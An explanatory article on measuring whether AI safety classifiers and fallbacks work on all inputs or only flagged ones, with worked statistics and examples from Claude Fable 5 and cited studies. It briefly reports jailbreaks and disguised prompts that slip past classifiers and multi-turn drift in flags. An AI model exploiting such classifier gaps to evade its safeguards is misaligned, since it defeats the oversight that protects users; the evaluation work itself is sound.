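# Testing whether an AI safeguard works on all inputs or only on flagged ones

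## What safeguards act on and what a flag is

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output. Companies that offer large language models (programs that answer written requests, called prompts, by generating text) usually run several safeguards at once. Some can change the answer to any prompt, while others act only after a classifier, a program trained to sort inputs into classes, marks a prompt as suspect. This yes-or-no mark is called a flag, and it can apply to an input alone or to an input together with its answer.

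A safeguard that acts only on flagged prompts can work very well on those and do nothing about a harmful prompt that carries no flag. One that acts on every prompt may work on both flagged and unflagged harmful prompts, but it can also spoil answers to harmless questions. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were tested, and choosing those prompts sensibly takes some knowledge of how the safeguard determines which prompts to act on.

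### How a safeguard reaches a prompt

When a classifier flags a request, the bluntest response is to block it, so the user gets a refusal or an error message instead of an answer. Anthropic does this to people who try to extract the internal reasoning of its models Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which they could use to train a rival model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, no other model answers those requests either.

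A fallback is milder, since a less capable model answers the flagged request. On the same two models, a request for an exploit (code that attacks a flaw in software) can go to the older Opus 4.8. This protection works only if Opus 4.8 declines or lacks the skill to do much damage, so a test that only checks whether the switch happened misses part of the safeguard.

A flag can also add an instruction while the same model keeps responding. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions for one of the company's newest models, which include a notice that reminders may arrive "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". The listed reminders include a cyber warning, an ethics reminder, and one for long conversations that is apparently triggered by length rather than suspicion.

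An adjustment inside the model is even less visible. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it applied one to requests about building frontier language models. The original system card, the document in which the company discloses its safety testing, listed the methods as prompt modification, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in one direction) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (a small trained change to the model), as quoted by Gizmodo. Users saw no notice. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company estimated this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, and that it gave up the secrecy after researchers protested. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback. Hidden adjustments are a particular problem for outside testers, who may not be able to tell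 whether the safeguard caused a weak answer.

Refusal training needs no flag. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute every answer. The model uses the same altered weights for a question about cleaning products as for a request for a poison. A standing system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation, can also affect every answer within the product that uses it. Most of its instructions concern topics that most conversations never touch, but they could still influence answers about other things. Both safeguards could therefore change answers to harmless requests, but a test is needed to find out whether they do.

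### The classifiers of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is a convenient real example because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gives only to vetted partners and with the relevant safeguards lifted. Any effect of refusal training on the weights is therefore present in both models. Fable 5 adds classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model through its outputs, and a narrow set of frontier AI development tasks.

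The cybersecurity safeguard works in two stages. First, a probe, which is a very small classifier, screens all traffic using the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. Traffic with a suspicious result then goes to a second classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained for this task. The system uses both classifiers' results to determine whether to block the conversation.

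Anthropic modeled this on its earlier "constitutional classifiers", named for the written list of what to allow and what to forbid from which their training data comes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one such design in detail, built around Claude Sonnet 4. Its probe was linear, meaning that it computed a weighted sum of activations, in this case from all of the model's layers. For the traffic that the probe passed on, the system averaged the logits (raw scores, before conversion into probabilities) from the probe and a small external classifier.

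Using two stages saves compute. The probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, so running it on all traffic adds little computation, and the more compute-intensive classifier sees only a fraction of the traffic. Other companies do much the same. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys these systems, reports that Google's probe hands about 8% of traffic to a larger model, and describes a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model at OpenAI. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea back to 2001 work on object detection, in which a first layer that needed little compute rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

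For Fable 5, the flag is the final verdict, because that verdict triggers the block or the fallback. If the probe escalates a prompt and the second stage clears it, the prompt counts as unflagged and the user gets an ordinary answer from Fable 5. A harmful prompt can therefore escape if the probe doesn't escalate it or if the second stage clears it.

The response to a flag depends on where the request came from. In the Claude apps, an Opus model answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. In the interface that developers' programs use to call the model, a flagged request is blocked by default, with a stated reason, but developers can opt in to a fallback. At launch the substitute was Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, the substitutes are Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger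 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The line between flagged and unflagged prompts is not always clear. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a harmless question can trigger a fallback because of an attached document. After a switch, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If someone triggers the cybersecurity classifier and then asks for a soup recipe, Opus answers, even though the recipe request was not flagged. This alone makes the number of affected prompts differ from the number of flagged prompts.

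### What can go wrong in each of the four cells

Any prompt is either harmful or harmless, and either flagged or unflagged. A safeguard can fail in any of these four combinations.

When an input is **harmful and flagged**, the flag is correct, but the safeguard it triggers may still fail. The fallback model may comply with the request. If the safeguard is an added warning, the model may answer as it would have without the warning.

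A **harmful and unflagged** prompt is a missed prompt. The classifier's training data may not have covered the topic, or the user may have disguised the request. Safeguards that act only on flagged inputs do nothing here, so only those that act on every input still apply. Missed prompts are also hard to study because the service's records show them as ordinary traffic.

**A harmless input that is flagged** is a false alarm, and someone who did nothing wrong gets a refusal or a weaker answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade in the week of the launch. Some of this was deliberate. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and that it keeps a safety margin of requests that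 are very likely benign but still set off the classifier.

Reasonable people can also get different error rates for the same classifier because they disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic treats dual-use requests, which could help with either medicine or a weapon, as content that its biology classifier should catch. By that standard, a fallback on a vaccine researcher's virology question is a correct flag. A tester who judges by the researcher's purpose would call it a false alarm.

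**Harmless and unflagged.** Nearly all traffic belongs here, and a flag-triggered safeguard is supposed to leave it alone. The safeguard can still affect this traffic if a fallback lingers, as in the soup example, or if a programming error attaches the extra instruction to every conversation. Refusal training poses a more direct risk, because it may make the model cautious about innocent questions. Each of these harms is small, but they add up because the cell is so large.

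The flag rate, written λ, is the share of all inputs that the flag marks. Recall is the share of all harmful prompts that it marks. Companies tend to publish changes in something close to the flag rate. For example, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1 in early testing. A drop like that is an improvement if the flag raises fewer false alarms, but not if it misses harmful prompts that it used to catch. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is a claim about recall and needs separate evidence.

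### An invented service

A fixed example makes it easier to compare tests. The service below and its numbers are invented. The numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for Fable 5 or any other product.

The service receives 1,000,000 prompts, each in a separate conversation, so a fallback triggered by one prompt can't carry over to another. It flags 10,000 of them, including 2,000 of the 2,500 harmful prompts. The safeguard under test is a fallback to a weaker model for flagged prompts. With the fallback off, the main model gives harmful answers to half of the harmful prompts. Refusal training, which stays on throughout, can explain why the other half don't get harmful answers. With the fallback on, 2% of the flagged harmful prompts still get a harmful answer, as do half of the 500 missed ones, which still go to the main model. Harmless prompts never lead to a harmful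 answer.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Harmless prompts | 8,000 | 989,500 | 997,500 |
| All prompts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful answers, safeguard off | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Harmful answers, safeguard on | 40 | 250 | 290 |
| Reduction in harmful answers | 96% | 0% | 77% |

The flag rate λ is 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 1%, and recall is 2,000 / 2,500, or 80%. Four out of five flags are false alarms, although the classifier flags only 0.8% of harmless prompts. Harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 399 to 1, so even this low error rate produces more false alarms than there are harmful prompts. In the unflagged group, one prompt in 1,980 is harmful.

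The harmless, unflagged cell is so large that if the safeguard had a side effect that spoiled 1% of the answers there, it would spoil 9,895 answers, more than the 8,000 false alarms.

### Why 96% and 77% are easy to confuse

Both percentages describe the same 960 prevented harmful answers. Dividing by the 1,000 harmful answers that flagged prompts would otherwise have produced gives 96%. Dividing by the 1,250 that all prompts would have produced gives 76.8%, which rounds to 77%. The two figures are related by a simple product:

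overall reduction = (share of the original harmful answers that came from flagged prompts) × (reduction among flagged prompts) = 0.80 × 0.96 = 0.768

The 0.80 equals recall only because the main model answers half of the harmful prompts in both groups. Suppose instead that the missed prompts were the cleverly worded ones and the model answered all 500 of them harmfully. Harmful answers would then fall from 1,500 to 540, a reduction of 64%, while recall stayed at 80% and the reduction among flagged prompts stayed at 96%. The overall reduction therefore depends on how the model responds to the prompts that the flag misses, as well as on those two figures.

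The product also shows that there is more to gain from raising recall than from improving the fallback. A fallback that never gave harmful answers to flagged prompts would only raise the overall reduction from 77% to 80%. Raising recall to 90% with the same fallback would raise it to 86%.

Both figures can be called "the reduction in harmful answers", but the 96% is true only of flagged prompts, so a writer who drops the words "among flagged prompts" makes a false statement. The 96% is also much easier to obtain, because the service has a record of every flagged prompt, whereas the 500 missed ones are unmarked among 990,000 others. Even a tester who never looks at flags can get the higher figure by accident. If the test prompts are blatantly harmful, the flag will catch almost all of them, and the result will be near 96% and seem to apply to harmful prompts in general. Anyone who then applied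 it to the whole service would expect about 50 harmful answers to remain out of 1,250. There are 290, and 250 of them are answers to prompts that the flag missed.

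## Stating the claim and fixing the flag before testing

"The safeguard works" can mean at least five different things, and only some of them are true of the invented service.

| Claim | Is it true of the invented service? |
|---|---|
| The safeguard reduces harm among flagged inputs | Yes. Harmful answers fall from 1,000 to 40 |
| It also reduces harm among unflagged inputs | No. There are 250 harmful answers either way |
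| It changes unflagged inputs by less than a margin | Yes. It doesn't change them at all |
| Missed prompts are rarer than a stated rate | That depends on the rate. One unflagged input in 1,980 is a missed prompt |
| Total harm over all traffic is below a stated level | That depends on the level. There are 290 harmful answers per million inputs |

To test whether a safeguard reduces harm or leaves inputs alone, a tester has to find out what the system would have done without it. The claim about missed prompts doesn't need that comparison because it concerns only the flag, and it would still be true if the fallback model complied with every request. But the claim does need a clear denominator, because the 500 missed prompts are 0.05% of unflagged inputs and 20% of harmful prompts, and a company could truthfully publish either figure.

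A service can meet a limit on total harm for reasons unrelated to its safeguard. With the fallback off, the service gives 1,250 harmful answers per million inputs, which is already under a limit of 2,000, because so few of its users ask for anything harmful.

### How the effects in the two groups add up

An effect is the difference in an outcome, such as the rate of harmful answers, with the safeguard on and off. The average effect over all inputs follows from the effects in the two groups:

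Δ = λΔ_F + (1 − λ)Δ_U

Here Δ is the average effect over all inputs, Δ_F over flagged inputs, and Δ_U over unflagged inputs, and λ is the flag rate. Each effect is the rate with the safeguard on minus the rate with it off, so a negative effect means the safeguard lowered the rate.

In the invented service, the rate of harmful answers among flagged inputs falls from 10% to 0.4%, so Δ_F is −9.6 percentage points, and Δ_U is zero. The average effect is 0.01 × (−9.6) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.096 points, or 960 fewer harmful answers per million inputs. A low flag rate always shrinks the average. The formula works for differences in points, but percentage reductions, such as the 96% and 77%, need the earlier weight of 80% instead of the flag rate.

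*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) describes a shortened version of this formula that analysts use at companies that experiment on their own users. The analysts estimate a new feature's effect among people who encountered it, then multiply that by the share of people who did. This drops the second term, so it is correct only if the feature had no effect on everyone else. The equivalent assumption for a safeguard is that it has no effect on unflagged inputs. That is reasonable for a fallback that starts only after a flag, but for refusal training it is the assumption that needs testing.

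The second term can easily be larger, because the unflagged group has 99 times the weight. If a programming error made the model wrongly refuse an extra 0.1% of unflagged inputs, it would cause 990 wrongful refusals, compared with 960 harmful answers prevented.

A margin is the largest effect that the tester will treat as negligible. The tester has to agree to it in advance, because a tester who has seen the result can always choose a margin slightly above it. A sensible size depends on the outcome. A margin of 0.1 percentage points might be acceptable for wrongful refusals, but it is useless for harmful answers in the unflagged group, where only 0.025% of inputs get one. A safeguard could eliminate all 250 of those answers, or double them, and stay within the margin. A small test that finds no effect does not show that the effect is within the margin, since the test may have been too small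 to detect a larger one.

### Averages, named groups and single inputs

Even a well-chosen margin on Δ_U limits only an average. Suppose the unflagged group includes 4,950 questions from nurses about drug doses, and a safeguard makes the model refuse 990 of them while changing nothing else. The refusal rate in the unflagged group rises by 0.1 percentage points, but the nurses lose one answer in five. A tester who thought of nurses beforehand can sample their questions separately and set a margin for them, but can't do the same for a group that nobody thought of.

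The same problem affects claims about missed prompts. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested a classifier for medical chatbots, built by prompting GPT-4.1-mini, on 464 risky patient questions in five categories. The classifier mistook 5.4% of them for harmless questions. It missed 27.5% of the questions that invited health misinformation, but no more than 2.2% in any other category. By these rates, 22 of its 25 misses came from the misinformation category, so a service that gets many questions about vaccines should expect a miss rate much higher than 5.4%.

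A claim about a safeguard's effect on every input is much stronger, and no sample can establish it. If a safeguard spoils the answer to one of the 990,000 unflagged inputs, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including that input. The sample also contains none of the prompts that people will write next month. Even for a prompt in the sample, the evidence is limited, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 26% of the time and is run ten times, all ten answers will be harmless about 5% of the time.

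A system's design can sometimes show that a safeguard doesn't affect any unflagged prompt, which testing a sample can't establish. If the program sends every unflagged prompt to the same model with the same instructions, whether or not the fallback is enabled, the fallback can't affect any of them. Tests are still useful for finding programming errors that would invalidate this argument. The argument doesn't work for refusal training, because that changes the weights the model uses to produce every answer.

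There is no comparable argument that a safeguard stops every harmful request, either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards).

### How the source of the inputs changes the claim

Testers usually draw inputs from live traffic, a benchmark (a fixed collection of test tasks), or an adversarial set written to defeat the safeguard. Each source supports a different claim, even with the same classifier and threshold.

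The classifier in the invented service flags 80% of harmful prompts and 0.8% of harmless ones. Suppose it has the same error rates on a benchmark of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. It flags 400 of the harmful prompts and 4 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its flags are correct, compared with only 20% in live traffic. It flags 40% of all prompts on the benchmark and 1% in live traffic. Anyone who used the benchmark figures to describe the service would badly underestimate the share of flags that are false alarms.

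Error rates also change in practice. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares classifiers using AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored close to 1.0 on artificially generated conversations but 0.695 on human-written ones. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, stayed at 0.997. A tester with only the artificial conversations would have had no reason to prefer either classifier.

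Flag rates for Claude Fable 5 vary just as much. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the model fell back in 100% of tasks in the ProgramBench benchmark and at varying rates in others. Kilo, which makes a coding assistant, found that about 20% of its benchmark sessions triggered an intervention at launch. A flag rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing where the inputs came from.

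An adversarial set doesn't measure how often a safeguard fails for ordinary users, because its authors looked for prompts that succeed. It can show that a hole exists and roughly how much work it took to find. According to Anthropic's system card, testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single cyberattack questions. They needed about two more days to extend it to some tasks with several steps. The institute warned against using these times to measure how robust the safeguards are, since it had to adapt its methods to a new setting.

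Sometimes the inputs all come from one known attack. Anthropic reports that, in over 99% of cases, a retrained classifier blocks a bypass found by Amazon researchers. This figure applies only to that technique and doesn't show how well the classifier blocks others.

### Comparing answers with the safeguard on and off

After choosing the claim and the inputs, the tester sends each prompt through the system twice, once with the safeguard on and once with it off. These two setups are called the arms of the test. Everything else should be the same in both arms, including the model version, the standing instructions and the tools. If the safeguard is a fallback to a substitute model, the "on" arm has to include that model, because the user receives its answer.

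Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 is a natural way to measure the effect of Fable 5's added classifiers. To measure the effect of refusal training, a tester would need a version of the model from before that training.

One answer per arm isn't enough to judge a single prompt. If a prompt draws a harmful answer half the time in both arms, the arms will disagree on it half the time even though the safeguard has no effect. These chance disagreements cancel out over many prompts, so a tester who only wants an average effect usually gains more from adding prompts than from repeating old ones. Repeated answers matter more when the claim is about particular prompts. In the invented service, the main model gives harmful answers to half of the harmful prompts. One answer per prompt can't show whether half of the prompts always succeed or all of them succeed half the time. In the second case, a user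 who sends a prompt twice has a 75% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write exploits for 41 known software flaws. Mythos 5 got five attempts at each flaw, while some of the other models got three. Repeating the attempts also helps because one lucky step early in a long task can determine the outcome of the whole attempt.

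### Freezing the flag and choosing a unit

The flag has to stay the same during the test, or the flagged group will change halfway through. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it days later because of US export controls. When the model returned on July 1, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. Kilo ran the same 445 benchmark sessions on both versions, and the number with an intervention rose from 88 to 98, a small change that could be partly chance. But a tester who took the flags from June and the answers from July would assign some prompts to the wrong group.

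The threshold, the score above which the classifier raises a flag, also needs to be fixed before testing. A tester who tries several thresholds on the test data and reports the best one will overstate how good the flag is. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, chose their thresholds on separate validation data before looking at the test set. They also found that a threshold set on one kind of input may not work on another. When they set one classifier's threshold using prompts with complete answers and then gave it prompts alone, the classifier flagged almost all of them.

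A tester also has to decide whether to count flags by prompt, by turn (one message and its answer) or by conversation, because the rates can differ. In Kilo's July run, an intervention occurred in 22% of sessions, but the fallback model handled only 16% of steps. In 53 sessions, it handled every step. False alarms also accumulate in longer conversations. If a flag wrongly marks 1% of turns, independently of one another, 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations will contain at least one false alarm.

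Counting by conversation can also hide what happened before the flag. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes, after an average of 27 turns. That is a recall of over 99% by episode, but it doesn't measure whether the model had already done something useful for an attacker before the flag.

One way to handle this is to label the turn at which a conversation becomes harmful. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, does this to train a classifier. It finds the first offending answer in a conversation and discards all later turns. It labels the conversation up to and including that answer as unsafe, and the same conversation ending at the previous answer as safe. A test with labels like these can distinguish a flag that fires in time from one that fires too late.

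### Recording the flag in both arms

To estimate Δ_F, a tester needs to know which inputs are in the flagged group in each arm of the test, with the safeguard on and with it off. Turning off a safeguard often turns off its classifier too, so the "off" arm has no record of flags. The classifier should keep running in that arm and record its results without acting on them. Anthropic reports flags for ExploitBench episodes that apparently ran without safeguards, so it seems to have done this.

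The order of two lines of code can spoil this record. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, describe a LinkedIn experiment with a promotional box that disappeared after a user had seen it a few times. The program checked whether to hide the box before it recorded that the user was in the experiment. Only users in the "on" arm could reach the point where the program hid the box, so the most active of them were missing from the results. Recording users before checking whether to hide the box fixed the problem.

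If the "off" arm has no flags, a tester can try to estimate which of its inputs would have received one, but recording the flag is much easier. Deng and colleagues tried such an estimate in an experiment with 2.5 million users, 5% of whom activated a new feature when it was available to them. They used earlier data about the users to predict who in the other arm would have activated it. Their first attempt failed a check for bias by a very wide margin, and they had to add data about what users did during the experiment.

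*Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) compares outputs directly instead of using flags, and counts an input as affected if the outputs in the two arms differ. This suits a system that always gives the same output for the same input. But a language model often words its answer differently on a second attempt, so nearly every prompt would seem affected.

### When the flag reads the answer

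So far, the same prompt has received the same flag in both arms. The flags can differ if the classifier also reads the answer. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5, for example, respond to harmful outputs as well as harmful requests.

Mishra and colleagues sent about 6,000 prompts to seven small and medium-sized open models and had another model judge whether each answer complied with a malicious request. The prompts' original labels agreed with these judgments only 50.46% of the time, mostly because models gave safe answers to prompts labeled malicious. Part of the gap comes from the labels, since some of the source data used "malicious" to mean an attempt to override the model's instructions, not a request for something harmful. But harm also depended heavily on the model, since only 18 of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model drew one from all seven.

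Reading the answers improved the classifiers. After additional training, four of the five tested were correct in 46–49% of their flags when given only the prompt, and in 58–64% when also given the answer. Having the answer also helped them catch more of the harmful exchanges. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompt-only flags, because the classifiers had trained on prompts with answers, but it still suggests that testers will encounter many flags that use the answer.

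A safeguard changes answers, so it can also change which exchanges get flagged. Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts about dangerous topics, 800 plainly worded and 200 disguised. The tester sends each prompt to a model twice, once with a standing instruction to be careful and once without. A classifier flags answers that discuss the topic in detail but not brief refusals.

| | Instruction off | Instruction on |
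|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded prompts (800) | 240 harmful answers, 800 flags | 0 harmful answers, 0 flags |
| Disguised prompts (200) | 160 harmful answers, 200 flags | 140 harmful answers, 200 flags |
| Harmful share of flagged exchanges | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 140 / 200 = 70% |
| Harmful share of all exchanges | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 140 / 1,000 = 14% |

The instruction reduces harm for both kinds of prompt, but the harmful share of flagged exchanges rises from 40% to 70%. This happens because the model now refuses the plainly worded prompts, so only the difficult ones are still flagged. Someone who looks only at flagged exchanges may therefore conclude that the instruction backfired.

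The error can also make a useless safeguard seem effective. Suppose the instruction only makes the model use vaguer language, so the classifier no longer flags 200 of the 400 harmful answers. The harmful share of flagged exchanges falls to 200 out of 800, or 25%, although users receive as many harmful answers as before.

Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, because the groups depend on something that happened after the treatment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that the bias can go in either direction and be of any size. It is easy to overlook. They found practices that risk it in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals.

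LinkedIn had a problem very similar to that of a flag based on responses. Its engineers tested a new job recommendation system on people whom a classifier had labeled as not actively looking for work. The new system was better, so people viewed more job pages. The classifier then relabeled some of them as active job seekers, which removed them from the experiment. Chen and colleagues report that about 10% of the company's experiments that analyzed only affected users had some kind of bias.

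### Keeping the two groups comparable

The safest remedy is to determine the flag from the prompt alone, before either arm produces an answer, and use that result in both arms. This works perfectly if the real flag depends only on the prompt, but if it also depends on the answer, the test will cover a somewhat different flagged group.

A tester can still use a flag that reads responses by running it on answers from the "off" arm and applying those verdicts to the same prompts in both arms. The safeguard can't influence the verdicts because the model gave those answers without it. In the example above, all 1,000 prompts would stay in the flagged group, and the harmful share would correctly fall from 40% to 14%.

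The answers used to set the flag should not also be used to measure harm. Suppose every prompt draws a harmful answer half the time, the safeguard does nothing, and the tester flags the prompts whose answers in the "off" arm were harmful. All the flagged prompts then have harmful answers in the "off" arm, but only about half do in the "on" arm, so the useless safeguard seems to cut harm in half. The solution is to use one answer per prompt to set the flag, then generate new answers in both arms to measure harm.

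A tester can also ignore the flag and compare all inputs in one arm with all inputs in the other. This estimates Δ without the risk of comparing mismatched groups, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from flagged inputs.

Some checks can catch mismatched groups. Analyzing only the affected group requires assuming that whether a unit enters it doesn't depend on the treatment that unit or anyone else receives. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states this assumption and recommends tests before such an analysis. Chen and colleagues check whether the groups have the expected sizes. With two arms of equal size, this check would expose the mismatch between 1,000 and 200 flags in the example above.

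The size check can miss smaller shifts. If two equal arms contained different random prompts and had 1,000 and 940 flags, the test statistic would be 30²/970 + 30²/970, or about 1.9. That is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, so the check would pass even if the safeguard had removed 60 prompts from the flagged group. Equal sizes are weak evidence too, since some prompts may have left the group while others joined. Montgomery and colleagues warn that passing such a check isn't evidence that the treatment had no influence on the groups. When both arms use the same prompts, comparing the flags one prompt at a time is better.

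### Flags that change during a conversation

In a conversation, a flag can depend on the safeguard even if it isn't based on the latest answer. The classifier's input usually includes earlier turns, and the safeguard may have changed the answers in them. So from the second turn on, the classifier can flag a message in one arm but not flag the same message in the other.

Sheoran and Hao measured how one classifier's labels changed over four turns. Their test starts with a patient's question. An attacking model then reads the conversation and writes three follow-up messages meant to draw out unsafe medical advice. The classifier assigns each message to one of five risk categories or calls it benign. When the classifier detects a risk, the system adds a warning, naming the category, to the message before GPT-4.1-mini answers.

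| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier chooses the correct category | 95.5% | 62.4% | 52.8% | 48.5% |
| Classifier calls the message benign | 0.9% | 7.1% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe answers without the warning | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Unsafe answers with the warning | 17.2% | 46.1% | 29.0% | 26.6% |

Accuracy falls from 95.5% to 48.5%, but the flag does not collapse. By turn 4, nearly all of the errors confuse one risk with another, and the system still adds a warning. For a yes-or-no flag, the relevant figure is how often the classifier calls a risky message benign. That rate rises about eightfold at turn 2, then falls again.

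The warning's effect changes much more, reducing unsafe answers by 17.6 points at turn 1 and by 52.2 points at turn 4, so a claim about this safeguard should name the turn. Even if every missed message led to an unsafe answer, misses at the measured rate would explain only about 7 of the 46 points that remain at turn 2. GPT-4.1-mini must therefore have given most of those unsafe answers despite a warning, and a better classifier would do little to prevent them.

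Sheoran and Hao measured false alarms only on single messages, where the classifier flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. It is unclear how often the classifier would flag a harmless conversation by turn 4.

The amount of conversation a classifier sees can matter as much as the turn. In *PsychoPass* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 caught 24% of harmful conversations when it saw six turns, but 16% when the last turn was missing. A tester who shortens conversations to save money therefore changes the flag being tested.

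To keep flags comparable across turns, a tester can replay a fixed conversation up to a chosen turn and switch the safeguard on only for the next answer. Both arms then have the same history and the same flag. But nobody in a replay reacts to the new answer, while a real attacker who is refused will try something else. Letting an attacker respond freely in each arm captures this, but the conversations diverge after the first answer. The tester can then compare all conversations in one arm with all those in the other, or group them by the flag on the opening message. Comparing only messages flagged at turn 3 would repeat the error that made a fall from 40% to 14% look like a rise to 70%.

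## Testing a random sample of all inputs

The all-inputs test compares the two arms on a random sample of everything the system receives, so it doesn't depend on which inputs are in the flagged group. It estimates Δ, which includes any effect on unflagged inputs, even an unexpected one.

### Drawing, running and grading the sample

The tester lists every prompt the service received in a fixed period and uses a random number generator to pick from the list. Taking the latest 10,000 prompts is easier, but they may all come from one evening, when people ask for different things than they do on a Monday morning. If the tester throws out prompts that look dull or garbled, the result no longer applies to all traffic.

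Testers can run recorded prompts through both arms, since switching the safeguard off for real users would give some of them harmful answers. They should alternate between the arms instead of finishing one before starting the other. Otherwise, if the company changes the model halfway through, the change will look like an effect of the safeguard.

A grader then decides whether each answer is harmful, without knowing which arm it came from, and the tester compares the rates of harmful answers in the two arms. Graders make mistakes, which need a separate correction, but the calculations below mostly assume correct grades.

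### Dilution and the number of prompts

In the invented service, the fallback lowers the rate of harmful answers by 9.6 percentage points among flagged prompts, but by 0.096 points over all prompts, from 0.125% to 0.029%. This shrinking of the measured effect is called dilution. The fallback prevents the same number of harmful answers in both cases, but the smaller drop is much harder to distinguish from chance.

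To find out how many prompts the test needs, call the two overall rates p₁ = 0.00125 (off) and p₂ = 0.00029 (on), and let n be the number of prompts in each arm. If the arms contain different random prompts, the standard error, which measures how far the observed difference typically strays from the true one, is

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

At the usual 5% significance level, the tester declares an effect if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A useless safeguard would pass this threshold by luck 5% of the time. The test also needs a good chance of detecting a safeguard that works, which statisticians call power. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to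 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For the invented service, the terms in the square brackets are 0.0012484 and 0.0002899, which add up to 0.0015383. Dividing that sum by the squared difference, 0.00096² or 0.0000009216, gives 1,669. Multiplying by 2.80² (about 7.85) gives about 13,100 prompts per arm.

The grader therefore has to read 26,200 answers, of which about 16 can be expected to be harmful with the safeguard off and 4 with it on. With counts this small, the formula is only approximate, and an exact test needs somewhat more prompts. A much smaller test is close to useless, because with 1,000 prompts per arm there is a 29% chance that the "off" arm contains no harmful answers, in which case the safeguard would have nothing to prevent.

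Using the same prompts in both arms reduces the number of prompts needed, because both arms then contain the same number of harmful requests. If the main model's answer to a harmful prompt is as unpredictable as a coin flip, the number falls from 13,100 to about 10,600. It falls further if the model is more consistent.

Dilution makes an effect even harder to detect when the outcome is common among unflagged prompts. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the weaker fallback model gives more poor answers, and 10% of all answers are poor without it. If the fallback doubles that rate among flagged prompts, the overall rate rises from 10% to only 10.1%. The rate among the other 99% of prompts stays the same on average, but it varies from sample to sample by much more than 0.1 points.

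| Effect | Rate over all prompts, off → on | Prompts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback prevents harmful answers to flagged prompts | 0.125% → 0.029% | 13,100 |
| Fallback doubles poor answers to flagged prompts | 10% → 10.1% | 1,400,000 |
| Another safeguard adds wrongful refusals throughout traffic | 1% → 2% | 2,300 |

The second row requires 1.4 million prompts, which is more than the service receives. To detect this effect, a tester has to look at flagged prompts separately, which takes a far smaller sample. The all-inputs test does well in the third row because the effect, though only one percentage point, occurs on every input, so unaffected inputs don't dilute it.

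### The same arithmetic in a test of agent guards

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) provides a real example of an average that hides a larger effect. The paper studies guards, which are models that approve or block an AI agent's proposed actions. It examines whether superficial features of a test set, such as tag and tool names, influence a guard's decisions.

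One of their test sets marks text from outside sources with a tag called INFORMATION. They replaced this tag with one that labels the text as untrusted and external, without changing the text itself. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the guard, judge 64 recorded steps three times with each tag. Half of the steps were labeled "safe" and half "unsafe".

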